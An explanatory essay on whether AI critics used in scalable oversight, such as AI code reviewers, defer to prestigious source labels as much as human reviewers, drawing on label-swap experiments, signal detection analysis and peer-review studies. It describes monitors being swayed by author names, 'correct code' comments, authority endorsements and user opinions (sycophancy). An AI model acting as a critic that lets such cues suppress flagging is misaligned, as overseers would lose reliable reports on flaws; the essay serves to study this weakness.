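# Whether AI critics used in oversight may defer as much as human reviewers do

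## What an AI critic does and what it means to defer

AI critics are models that look for flaws in other models' work to help people oversee it. They are one method of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, described the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In the paper's first experiment, participants who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant answered questions better than the assistant did alone, and better than they did without it. A critic has a narrower role than that assistant, since it only reports what is wrong with answers that others give.

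Human reviewers go easier on work from prestigious or trusted sources, and AI critics can do the same. How much this should count against a critic is an open question. A critic works alongside a human reviewer, so it adds little as a second check if both go easier on work from the same sources. An equally deferential critic may therefore not be good enough, even though organisations already depend on human reviewers with the same weakness.

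### Producer, critic and overseer

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives a small example of what an AI critic does. A user asks ChatGPT for a Python function that opens a file but refuses access to anything outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with the directory's name. CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to write critiques, comments that the check is insecure because a user could get round it with a symbolic link or a similarly named directory. For instance, a folder named "/safedir_old" starts with the same characters and could pass.

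Now suppose the function arrives in a pull request, a set of changes that a programmer submits for inclusion in a shared codebase, and an engineer has to approve it. ChatGPT is the producer, whose work is under review, and CriticGPT is the critic. The engineer is the overseer, who reads the comment and then accepts the code or sends it back. Producers can also be people, as they still often are in most software firms.

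This arrangement is now routine at the large AI companies. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model reviews every pull request at OpenAI. It comments on 36% of those written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent, and the same underlying model does both the writing and the reviewing. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of AI agents that search nearly every pull request at the company for bugs, while a human still decides whether to approve it. The product's documentation, Anthropic's *Code Review*, adds that findings are tagged by severity and neither approve nor block the change. In one case, the agents marked a one-line change as critical because it would have broken authentication for a live service. Such a change normally gets a quick approval, and the engineer said they would not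 have caught the problem alone.

A critic also influences the overseer when it reports no flaws. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. If a critic overlooks a flaw because the work carries a respected name, the engineer gets a clean review of code they were already inclined to trust.

### Deference and the label-swap test

Deference is the fall in a reviewer's readiness to flag a flaw when the same work carries a more authoritative source label. As a formula:

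deference = P(flag | flaw, low-status label) − P(flag | flaw, high-status label)

The first term is the probability that the reviewer flags a flawed item when it bears, say, a junior developer's name. The second is the same probability under a senior's name. Zero means the label makes no difference on average, and a negative value means the reviewer flags flawed items more often under the senior's name.

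The formula requires the same work under both labels, which everyday records seldom provide. Murphy-Hill and colleagues analysed more than two million code reviews at Google and found that senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of heavy pushback than junior ones. Reviewers may have favoured the senior engineers, or the senior engineers' code may have been better. A label-swap test removes the second explanation because the experimenter keeps the work identical, changes only its stated source, and compares the verdicts.

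Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, ran such a test on 447 software engineers at Microsoft. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, randomly paired with fictional authors, two "Level 1" engineers and two "Principal" engineers. Engineers rated identical code higher when its author had the senior title. By a rough calculation, bias of this size would account for about a third of the gap at Google, but this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because it compares ratings with recorded behaviour.

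The choice of what to record can affect whether an experiment finds deference. In the same experiment, the title had no detectable effect on how many comments reviewers left. The formula defines deference in terms of flags, and a reviewer may think less of a junior's code without reporting more problems in it.

Researchers can run the same test on models. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) had eight models check code for security vulnerabilities. One version of the prompt attributed the code to a principal security engineer who had worked at Google's Project Zero, a well-known vulnerability research team, and another attributed it to a newly hired junior developer. Their "recall gap" is the share of vulnerable code flagged under the junior label minus the share flagged under the senior one, which is the same as the deference formula. They also ran a prompt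 that mentioned no author, which shows whether the senior label makes a model flag less or the junior label makes it flag more.

A critic can have an average deference of zero and still respond to labels, if their effects cancel out across the items tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap close to zero in this test, but it cleared 12 vulnerabilities under the senior name that it flagged under the junior one, and did the reverse with 15 others.

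Not every label effect is about status. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, told ten models that a set of story elements was either "your own selection" or the selection of "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. All ten gave higher scores under the first label. This is favouritism towards oneself rather than deference to authority, though it could matter where producer and critic are the same model. Other experiments vary whether work is attributed to a human or an AI. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) did this with literary prose, testing both human readers and 13 models. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) showed programmers the same code segments with and without a label that attributed them to a language model. Whether "AI" is the more authoritative label depends on who is reading, so the experimenter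 has to establish which label ranks higher before calling the difference deference.

### Seeing a flaw and speaking up

Take an invented critic that reviews 100 flawed and 100 sound pieces of code, first under a junior's name and then under a senior's.

| Name on the work | Flawed items flagged | Sound items flagged | d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
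| Senior | 60 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 2.00 | 0.75 |

Its deference is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. That number could have two different causes. The senior's name might make the critic worse at telling flawed code from sound code, as happens when a reader stops paying attention. Or the critic might detect as much as before but require stronger evidence before it reports a flaw.

Signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception, separates the two. It treats every item as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence of a flaw. Flawed items give more on average, but the two bell curves overlap, and the reviewer flags whatever lies above a threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"). The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them is the criterion, c. With H for the share of flawed items flagged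 and F for the share of sound items flagged (the false alarms), the standard formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. A higher c means more reluctance to flag. Under the junior's name, d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and c is 0.22. Under the senior's name, d′ is 0.25 + 1.75 = 2.00 and c is 0.75.

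Sensitivity has hardly changed, while the threshold has moved by half a standard deviation. If d′ had stayed at 2.12 and only the threshold had moved, the critic would have flagged 62 of the flawed items under the senior's name. The threshold shift therefore accounts for about 18 of the 20 lost flags. The other two could easily be sampling noise, since with 100 items of each kind the standard error of each d′ is above 0.2.

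Overall accuracy would have hidden all this. It falls from 85% to 78% in the example, as if the critic had become less able. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in real data, except that the threshold moved the other way. Five models accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations, which came with increasingly elaborate accounts of how they had been produced. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Sensitivity did not fall (d′ went from 2.42 to 2.68), but c dropped from −0.94 to −1.58, and the models rejected 60% of the correct recommendations instead of 39%.

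Cacioli (2026) points out in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that a model that cannot discriminate needs better training data or a better architecture, whereas a model that discriminates well but has a badly placed threshold needs recalibration. He also cautions that the simple formulas assume both bell curves are equally wide, which they never were in his tests of three small models on factual questions. When the widths differ, changing only the threshold also slightly changes the calculated d′, so small differences in d′ deserve little weight.

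The figures from Shahriar and colleagues allow the same calculation for a real critic. Llama 3.3 flagged 56% of vulnerable and 52% of harmless code under the junior's name, against 38% and 34% under the senior's. That gives a d′ of about 0.09 for the junior and 0.12 for the senior, with c at −0.11 and 0.35. Again the threshold moved while sensitivity stayed about the same. But a d′ of 0.1 is barely better than guessing, so a label could hardly have lowered it further. The result is good evidence that labels shift thresholds, but much weaker evidence that they leave a capable critic's sensitivity intact.

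For the same shift in threshold, the formula gives a lower deference when flaws are easier for the reviewer to see. If the invented critic had a d′ of 4 and its threshold moved by the same amount, the share of flawed items it flags would fall only from 96% to 89%, a deference of 0.07 instead of 0.20. A critic can therefore score as less deferential than a human just because it is better at finding bugs. That is a real improvement for an engineer who wants flaws caught, but it would shrink as the work got harder.

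A high threshold can be reasonable. Trębacz and colleagues accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in exchange for fewer false alarms because they reasoned that engineers ignore a noisy reviewer. They weigh what a correct finding saves against the effort of checking it and the damage from a wrong one. In the invented example, treating the senior like the junior would catch 20 more flaws per 100 flawed items and add 6 false alarms per 100 sound ones. If 5 in 100 items have a flaw, that means one extra catch and nearly six extra false alarms per 100 items.

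### Deference to the overseer

A critic can also defer to the person it reports to. Suppose the engineer writes, "I've been through this and it looks fine, just give it a last check." If the critic then keeps quiet about the flaw in the path check, it is deferring to the engineer's opinion, whoever wrote the code. Researchers usually call this sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with what a user believes. Shahriar and colleagues left it out of their study because it requires a user who has stated a belief, and an author's name on a file is not a stated belief.

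Deference to the overseer also needs a different test, in which the experimenter keeps the work and its source label fixed and varies what the overseer has said. Hiding the author's name would remove deference to the producer but not deference to the overseer. The two can occur together, as when an engineer asks for a review of their own code and mentions that they are happy with it. Here, "deference" without qualification means deference to the producer.

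### Two standards, and several meanings of "human-level"

Under the human-parity standard, a critic is acceptable if it performs at least as well as expert human reviewers and defers no more than they do. Supporters of this standard can point out that people already trust such reviewers with important decisions. Under the stricter standard, a critic must defer less than expert human reviewers. The main reason is joint misses, which are flaws that both the critic and the overseer fail to catch. Neither standard requires zero deference. If expert reviewers have a deference of 0.20, a critic with the same deference can meet the human-parity standard but not the stricter one.

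Both depend on a human baseline, and it is not obvious which humans should supply it. McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python. The models caught many more of the planted bugs, but the researchers cautioned that this group did not represent the best possible human performance and that some people could surely beat the models. A critic may therefore be above human level when compared with the average paid reviewer and below it when compared with the best specialist. The specialist who is best at finding flaws may also not be the least deferential. Butler and colleagues found no significant difference between senior and junior reviewers in how much the author's title swayed them.

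The critic could also be compared with a panel, in which case the result depends on how the panel decides. Suppose three reviewers each behave like the invented critic and make independent errors. If one flag from any of them is enough, the panel catches 99% of flaws under the junior's name and 94% under the senior's, a deference of about 0.06, but it also wrongly flags 27% and 12% of sound items. If two of the three must agree, it catches 90% and 65% of flaws, and deference rises to 0.25. A critic with a deference of 0.10 would fail against the first panel and pass easily against the second, even though both have the same reviewers.

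Reviewers' working conditions matter as much as who the reviewers are. The contractors in the CriticGPT study spent a median of about fifty minutes on each item and could run the code. Anthropic, which sells its review tool and so has an interest in showing the limits of human review, says many ordinary pull requests are only skimmed. It reports that just 16% of its own received substantive comments before it began using the tool. A reviewer who skims has little to judge by except the author's name. Butler and colleagues expect people to rely on status most when they know little else about the author. If the same holds for people who have barely read the code, the hurried reviewer would be both the most realistic human benchmark and the easiest one for a deferential critic to match.

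## How much human reviewers and AI critics defer

Most experiments on deference in people come from scientific peer review, because journals and conferences can choose whether to show reviewers the authors' names. Experiments on models use code, exam questions and simulated peer review. The two sets of experiments have rarely used the same kind of work, the same labels or the same measure of the reviewer's decision, so it is hard to say whether AI critics defer more or less than people.

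### How names change human verdicts

The largest human effect comes from a test with a single finance manuscript. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, had the editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invite about 3,300 researchers to review it. Two economists at the same university wrote the manuscript. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in 2002, had about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua, an early-career research associate, had 42. Each reviewer saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's, or neither. Of those who saw Inoua's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw Smith's.

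The rejection rates for the two names differ by 43 percentage points. With about 100 reviewers per version, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 30 to 55 points, so the effect is large even at the low end. Compared with the anonymous version, Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by 26 points and Inoua's raised it by 17.

This was only one paper, and a Nobel laureate is an extreme label. Nobody had established whether the paper deserved rejection, so the 43 points measure a fall in recommendations to reject, not in the flagging of real flaws. Some reviewers who rejected the version under Inoua's name may have been too harsh on a sound paper.

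Names also affected who agreed to review. Of the researchers who answered an invitation naming Smith, 38.5% accepted, compared with 28.5% of those who answered one naming Inoua. This did not affect the 43-point gap, which comes only from reviewers whose invitation named no author. When the invitation named Inoua, the reviewers who accepted were milder, and his disadvantage against fully anonymous review was no longer statistically significant. The results of everyday human review therefore depend on who volunteers as well as how they judge. An AI critic reviews whatever it receives, so its results don't depend on who volunteers.

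Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, tested labels more ordinary than Smith's name on many papers. Each submission to a conference on web search and data mining had four reviewers from the committee, only two of whom could see the authors' names and affiliations. Seeing this information multiplied the odds that a reviewer would recommend acceptance by 1.63 for famous authors, 1.58 for top universities and 2.10 for top companies. A paper that otherwise had an even chance would have a 62%, 61% or 68% chance, respectively. Smith's name multiplied the odds of avoiding rejection by about 3.2 compared with the anonymous manuscript.

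*The role of author identities in peer review* calls the WSDM experiment perhaps the best-known of its kind in computer science, but also points to published concerns about its design and methods. Reviewers for an orthopaedic surgery journal were more likely to recommend a mock manuscript from distinguished authors than one from anonymous authors, according to Henry, in *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige*. In Information Matters' *Does Double-blind Peer Review Reduce Bias?*, researchers describe their study of a conference that began hiding authors' names in 2018. After the change, the most-cited third of research groups received lower ratings, but seldom low enough to affect whether a paper was accepted, and the least-cited third gained nothing. For short abstracts, the evidence of bias based on country and institution was weak, according to *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related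 status bias in the peer review of abstracts*.

Human deference evidently depends a lot on the setting, and the overview *The present and future of peer review* calls biases in peer review "highly sensitive to context". So no single number defines the human-parity standard. A critic whose verdicts shifted by ten points would be deferring less than the finance reviewers but much more than people rating abstracts.

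### Whether people also report fewer flaws

The comparison with an AI critic depends mostly on whether a respected name makes people find or mention fewer flaws. The evidence on this is more limited and less consistent than the evidence on verdicts.

In some experiments the label mainly changed what people would do with the work. *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion*, a systematic review, describes a test by Harris in which people rated research abstracts from 0 to 100. Each abstract was labelled as coming from either a high-income or a low-income country. A high-income source raised ratings for strength of evidence by only 1.35 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. It raised ratings for relevance and for how likely people were to recommend the abstract to a colleague by 4.50 points. Butler and colleagues found a similar pattern among Microsoft engineers, with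 a clear effect on ratings but not on comments.

Huber and colleagues, by contrast, found that Smith's name raised all six ratings, including the one for whether the data supported the conclusions. A strong enough label may therefore change how people see the work itself. But a rating is still an overall impression, and a reviewer can give a lower one without finding more errors.

Researchers can measure missed flaws directly by planting them. In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn sent reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* a paper with eight deliberate weaknesses. The reviewers commented on about two on average, and hiding the authors' identities made no significant difference. In 2008, Schroter and colleagues ran a similar test with papers that each contained nine major errors. Reviewers found fewer than three on average, and training them helped only slightly. In both studies, reviewers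 typically missed most of the planted errors even though no famous name was on the paper. Some of these misses may be flaws they saw but considered unimportant, since reviewers of journal articles don't list everything they notice.

Such low catch rates limit how much deference a test can find. A reviewer who flags 25% of flaws under a junior's name cannot lose more than 25 points under a senior's. If the senior's name moved this reviewer's threshold as far as it moved the invented critic's, by about half a standard deviation, the reviewer would flag about 11% of flaws. That is a deference of 0.14, compared with about 0.18 for the invented critic. The reviewer would appear less deferential despite losing more than half of their catches, while the critic lost less than a quarter. If people catch few flaws to begin with, requiring a critic to defer no more than they do can therefore be stricter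 than it looks.

Human reviewers are also hard to observe without any label. Murphy-Hill and colleagues hid authors' names in more than 5,000 code reviews by 300 engineers at Google, and the reviewers could often guess who had written the code. People who work on the same codebase know who is responsible for which parts of it. The author's reputation may therefore still influence reviewers in an anonymous condition at a real company, so the experiment would understate the effect of a name.

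### AI critics and labelled code

One experiment on code allows a direct calculation of models' deference. For each of five programming languages, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected 200 correct and 200 incorrect solutions to beginner-level contest problems. They removed any existing comments and added a single line at the top, which attributed the code to an expert in one version and to a beginner in another. The models then judged whether each solution was correct.

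The table shows, for four of the models, the share of incorrect solutions each one flagged, averaged over C++, Python, Java and JavaScript. The last column is the beginner rate minus the expert rate.

| Model | Beginner comment | No comment | Expert comment | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 60% | 58% | 0.08 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 79% | 80% | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70% | 66% | 66% | 0.04 |
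| Llama 3.1 70B | 80% | 79% | 80% | 0.00 |

Each deference value is based on 800 incorrect solutions, so its standard error is at most about 0.025, and probably less because the same programs received every label. The effects for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are therefore real, but the effect for Gemini is less certain.

Most of the deference in the table comes from suspicion of beginners. Compared with no comment, GPT-4o flagged six points more of the incorrect code when a comment attributed it to a beginner and two points less when a comment attributed it to an expert. For Claude and Gemini, the expert comment made almost no difference. This is fairly reassuring for an overseer who worries about flaws in a senior engineer's code. The formula counts extra scrutiny of juniors and reduced scrutiny of seniors equally, although only reduced scrutiny lets through flaws that the critic would have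 caught without the comment.

In the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, Llama 3.3's threshold moved while its sensitivity stayed the same, but its sensitivity was already close to zero, so the result left open whether a more capable critic would keep its sensitivity. The same data help answer this, because GPT-4o could tell correct from incorrect code reasonably well. It wrongly flagged 19% of correct solutions under the beginner comment and 12% under the expert comment. Its d′ was 1.29 for beginners and 1.36 for experts, and its criterion c was 0.22 and 0.48. GPT-4o thus distinguished good code from bad about as well in both conditions, but required more evidence before flagging an expert's code.

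Claude 3.5 Sonnet's threshold also moved by about 0.25, from −0.50 to −0.26, and its d′ again hardly changed. The shift reduced Claude's catches less than GPT-4o's because Claude flagged more code under every label.

A critic that defers little in one test may defer more in another. Llama 3.1 70B showed no deference here, but the closely related Llama 3.3 lost 18 points when Shahriar and colleagues compared a newly hired junior with a principal security engineer. The stronger label may not fully explain the drop, because the model versions and tasks also differed. But "expert developer" in a code comment is a weaker claim to status than a career at a famous security team, and a company that tested only the weaker claim could wrongly conclude that its critic ignores status in general.

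Llama 3.1 did respond when Moon and colleagues inserted a different kind of comment, the words "correct code". The share of incorrect solutions it flagged fell by 23 points, compared with about 12 for GPT-4o and 17 for Claude. The comment names nobody, so this isn't deference to an author's status. But a producer that routinely assures reviewers its work is correct could cause them to miss errors in the same way, and a label-swap test that varied only the author would not detect this.

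The prompt also affects deference. Under the standard instructions, Gemini 2.0 Flash's deference on Python code was 0.076. It fell to 0.003 when Moon and colleagues told the model to generate test cases and base its evaluation on them. However, the same instructions reduced the share of correct solutions it accepted from 80% to 64%, and they did little against some of the other comments. The result is suggestive at most, since it comes from 200 incorrect solutions in a single language.

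Critics may also review work labelled with the name of an AI model. An informal experiment from 2026 tested how such names affected three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model saw short Python functions with a tag naming the supposed author and chose between merging the code and sending it for testing. Under the instructions, a test took three minutes and a merged bug took up two hours. Names changed the probability of merging by between 0.03 and 0.19 in most of the main comparisons, but the names that raised it differed from model to model.

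- gpt-oss-120b became more cautious whatever name it saw. The label that made it most cautious was "an external assistant", which has no reputation at all, and it was most lenient towards names from OpenAI, its own developer.
- Qwen3.6-27B trusted Anthropic's models most and its own family least. With English instructions, the name Claude Opus 4.6 raised its probability of merging by 0.19. With Polish instructions, the increase was only 0.03.
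- An invented model name made Qwen more willing to merge in English and slightly less willing in Polish.

Each of the three AI reviewers ranked the names consistently, but no two of their rankings were reliably similar. This is evidence against the idea that models have all learned the same ranking from the internet. It also means that we can learn little about one critic by testing another with one set of names.

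The experiment has serious limits as evidence on missed flaws. It used only 63 pairs of clean and buggy functions, and the reviewers ran with reasoning mode off. The main measure averaged the probability of merging over clean and buggy code, so an increase could mean more missed bugs, fewer unnecessary tests or both. Without a label, Qwen's probability of merging was 0.16 for clean code and 0.09 for buggy code. A reviewer that distinguishes clean from buggy code this poorly may rely on names more than a capable one would.

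### Papers, exam answers and debates

Simulated peer review is the closest match to the human experiments. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini ten papers already published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, attributing them to invented authors from Harvard, Stanford or one of two much less prestigious public universities in the same states. Acting as a reviewer, the model recommended rejection 6.7% of the time, rising to 7.2% for the less prestigious universities. It also gave those papers lower quality scores, by 1.0% as an editor and 0.6% as a reviewer. The editor's penalty appeared in every field and remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The difference in rejections was barely significant (p = 0.045).

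The half-point effect is tiny compared with the 43 points in the Huber experiment, but the choice of papers could explain much of that gap. All ten had passed a selective journal's review, so the model had little reason to reject any of them. As an editor, it rejected almost exactly 10% of submissions whether or not it could see an author. This is what would happen if it rejected one of the ten papers nearly every time and accepted the rest. If so, the decisions were too clear-cut for an author's name to change many of them. Howell and colleagues expect the prestige penalty to persist and possibly grow on weaker or unpublished papers.

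Showing the model an author's identity reduced its recommendations to reject by 1.7 points compared with blind review. The penalty for a less prestigious university was smaller than that, so even authors from those universities did better than anonymous ones. In the finance experiment, the little-known author did worse with human reviewers than an anonymous one. People and models may therefore differ in the direction of a label's effect as well as its size.

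Models can guess authors too, as the engineers at Google did. GPT-4o-mini identified from the text who wrote six of the ten papers, and Howell and colleagues had to alter titles and abstracts until it no longer could. They also describe two audits that found models favouring elite institutions. One covered more than 1,000 economics papers, and the other tested nine models on machine-learning papers. In the second, some biases that were faint in the final ratings were clearer in the probabilities the models gave to the possible ratings. So a critic can give the same verdict under both names in a clear case even though the probabilities have shifted, and that shift could change the verdict in a close case.

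Where the supposed expert gives an opinion, the effect can be much larger. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 open-weight models multiple-choice questions followed by one line stating that a person of a certain rank "thinks the answer is" a particular option. Some of these endorsements were wrong. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 normally answered 54% of a set of medical exam questions correctly. A wrong endorsement lowered that as follows:

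| Who endorsed the wrong answer | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −2 points |
| Third-year medical student | −3 points |
| Chief medical resident | −9 points |
| Board-certified physician | −36 points |

Most of the drop came at the last step. A test that compared only a student with a resident would have missed nearly all of it. Similarly, an AI critic could pass a test that used a mid-level engineer's name and still defer heavily to a chief scientist's.

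An endorsement from a low-ranking source sometimes seemed to make a model less likely to choose that answer. Gemma 2 9B lost 8 points of accuracy when a first-year student endorsed the correct option and gained 2 when the student endorsed a wrong one. The same model tended to follow a physician, gaining 27 points when the physician endorsed the correct option and losing 23 when the physician endorsed a wrong one.

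A few results are hard to explain as responses to authority. Qwen 2.5 14B answered 30% of a set of algebra questions correctly without an endorsement, and its accuracy rose by 11 points when a professor endorsed a wrong answer. Mammen and colleagues read the answers directly from the probabilities of the options, without letting the models write out any reasoning. At 30% on questions with five options, the model was close to guessing, and almost any added line might have changed its answers. The lack of written reasoning also weakens their finding that reasoning models are as susceptible to endorsements as other models.

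These endorsements also give a critic a stated opinion to agree with, such as a physician's wrong answer, whereas a senior's name on a file with a bug only identifies the author. The medical results may therefore be the better guide to how critics respond when a respected producer argues that its work is right.

Authority can also come from a role in a conversation. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, had two AI agents discuss which of two texts was better. One played a member of the general public, and the other had one of nine roles, such as judge, mentor or specialist. The researchers measured how often the member of the public agreed with the other agent's initial choice, before hearing from it and after the fourth turn. On one of the two datasets, agreement with GPT-4o rose by an average of about 2 points for roles with formal power, and about 8 points for roles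 that command respect or roles with expertise. With DeepSeek R1, the type of authority made little difference, and agreement rose by 10 to 12 points for all three.

In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues kept the conversation identical and changed only the second agent's role. When both GPT-4o agents played members of the public, the second agent's initial choice matched the first's 91% of the time. Calling the second agent a judge lowered this to 54%. A critic's job title could therefore affect how readily it disagrees, separately from any label on the work. The texts had no right answer, though, so a change of mind in these debates doesn't count as missing a flaw.

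Models can also respond to facts about an author other than rank. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (2025), Germani and Spitale asked four models how far they agreed with short statements and varied the stated author. All four agreed less when the author was supposedly Chinese, and the effect was especially strong in the model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. This suggests that a critic could treat some producers more leniently for reasons unrelated to their record, though it would be a stretch to call the effect deference, since nationality is not expertise.

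### Why nobody can yet certify "human-level deference"

To show that a critic defers no more than an expert human, someone would have to give both the same flawed work under the same labels. Huber et al. and Tomkins et al. tested only people, while Moon et al. tested only models. Howell et al. acknowledge that without human reviewers for the same manuscripts, they can't say whether GPT-4o-mini amplifies, mirrors or weakens the human pattern. They call matched reviews by people and models the natural next step.

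Two experiments come closer because they cover both people and models, but neither compares how often experts and AI critics overlook a flaw because a more senior person produced the work. The literary experiment in *The human-authorship halo* used labels that had nothing to do with seniority. Guiming Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, examined judges' biases and signalled authority by adding invented references to answers.

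Without a matched test, the results can at least be put on a common scale. The table shows each one as a shift in the reviewer's threshold, measured in standard deviations. This accounts for some reviewers rejecting or flagging far more often than others. For the finance reviewers and GPT-4o-mini, the conversion assumes that the label did not change sensitivity.

| Reviewers | Labels compared | Shift towards leniency |
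|---|---|---|
| Finance researchers (Huber and colleagues) | Nobel laureate and early-career researcher | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 (Shahriar and colleagues) | Principal security engineer and new junior developer | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o (Moon and colleagues) | Expert and beginner | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Moon and colleagues) | Expert and beginner | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Moon and colleagues) | Expert and beginner | 0.13 |
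| GPT-4o-mini (Howell and colleagues) | Famous and less prestigious universities | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Moon and colleagues) | Expert and beginner | −0.02 |

The existing results don't show that AI critics are less deferential than people, and the strongest reason is that the table cannot separate the effect of the reviewer from the effect of the label. The shift for people is more than twice that for the most deferential model in the table, but the shifts also roughly follow the strength of the labels, with a Nobel laureate at the top and a one-line comment near the bottom. Finance professors might well ignore a comment that an "expert" wrote something, and GPT-4o might respond strongly to a Nobel laureate.

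The models in the table are also old by the standards of the field. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and Howell and colleagues collected their responses between December 2024 and February 2025. Shahriar and colleagues measured a near-zero gap for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which might mean that newer models defer less, but might equally reflect differences between their test and Moon and colleagues' test.

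A precise matched test would need a lot of human work. Estimating the difference between human and critic deference to within 0.05 either way, with 95% confidence, would take about 1,500 judgements of flawed items per label from each kind of reviewer, if every judgement is independent. People would therefore have to make 3,000 judgements, which would take 2,500 hours at fifty minutes an item, roughly what the contractors in the CriticGPT study took. Different people would have to review the code under each label, because a person would recognise it the second time. A model can review the same code under both labels without remembering the first attempt, so its half of the test would cost less and be more precise.

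Even then, a single average would not be enough to certify a critic. The four models in the Moon experiment have an average deference of about 0.04, but GPT-4o's is nearly twice that and Llama 3.1 shows none. Gemini's figure fell almost to zero when its instructions changed, and Qwen's reaction to an unfamiliar name reversed when the instructions were in another language. Anyone claiming human-level deference would therefore have to specify the version of the critic, the prompt, the kind of work and the labels. The claim would also have to cover the most authoritative names the critic will see in practice, because the medical exam results suggest that a model can defer to the highest rank of expert even if it does not defer to several lower ranks.

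## The case that matching expert human reviewers is enough

Nobody has yet shown that an AI critic defers no more than expert human reviewers do. That could still be the right standard to aim for, and much of the case for it depends on who would review the work if the critic didn't.

### Who would do the review otherwise

Suppose a company has two engineers review every important change and wants a critic to replace the second. The critic catches the same share of flaws as that engineer, raises as many false alarms and has the same deference of 0.20. On these measures the company loses nothing by switching, and rejecting the critic for a weakness the company tolerated in the engineer would be inconsistent. The critic also costs less and doesn't get tired, so the company can have more of its work reviewed. The argument's weak point is that, even with equal rates, the new pair would catch fewer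 flaws if the critic tended to miss the same ones as the remaining engineer.

If there was never a second engineer, the alternative to the critic is one person working alone. A critic that catches a few of the flaws this person misses is an improvement even if it defers far more than an expert would, provided the person stays as careful as before. So comparing the critic with the real alternative supports requiring it to match human reviewers only when it replaces one. When the critic is an addition, the same reasoning supports a lower standard, that it be worth the resources it uses.

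A stricter standard could also delay critics that would already help. Suppose a company's engineers let 20 flawed changes through each month, and a deferential critic would catch 8 of them. A less deferential version would catch 10, but needs another six months of work. Waiting for it lets through 48 flaws that the first critic would have caught. At two extra catches a month, the better critic would need two years to make up for them. The case for the first critic is weaker if the two extra flaws are much more serious than the other eight, which is possible if senior engineers are responsible for the most critical systems. But the company may not have to choose, because it can use the first critic while developers improve it.

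Organisations have not waited for either standard before using AI critics. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI conference AAAI-26 had an AI reviewer assess all 22,977 submissions to its main track. Applying the stricter standard now would therefore mean restricting some critics already in use as well as holding back new ones.

Supporters of parity can also point out that people already accept human review as a safeguard despite knowing how unreliable it is. In 2014 and 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Researchers still rely on peer review to decide which findings to trust. If they tolerate that much inconsistency in people, they could arguably tolerate an AI critic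 with the same failings.

But tolerating inconsistency is different from tolerating deference. Some journals and conferences hide authors' names to keep reviewers from favouring famous ones, so they already want less deference than reviewers would naturally show. Scientists also have years to find an error after publication, whereas a flaw in approved code can do damage the same day. Acceptance of peer review is therefore fairly weak evidence about what an overseer should accept from a critic.

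The last argument is that researchers can measure what human reviewers find, but nobody can say exactly what an ideal reviewer would find. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares AI and human peer reviewers, starts from the premise that the true number of flaws in a manuscript is unobservable. A requirement to catch every flaw, or even 90% of them, would be impossible to check on real work.

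This is a good reason to use a human benchmark for catch rates, but a weaker one for deference. A label-swap test can measure deference without a complete list of flaws or a human baseline. Zero deference may not be ideal, since a source's reliability can be a reason to trust it, but an organisation could still set a limit of, say, 0.05 without knowing how any human reviewer would score.

### Human-level behaviour and stricter checks

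An AI safety researcher made a related argument in 2025 about when developers should let AI agents take over safety research from people. It compares handing over the work with continuing under human oversight, and leaves aside how safe either option is in absolute terms. Handing over is the safer option if two conditions hold:

- **Capability:** The agents are more capable than the people they replace in every respect that matters for the task.
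- **Trust:** The agents are more trustworthy than those people, meaning that they are about as safe as they appear in tests and will stay that way while they do the work.

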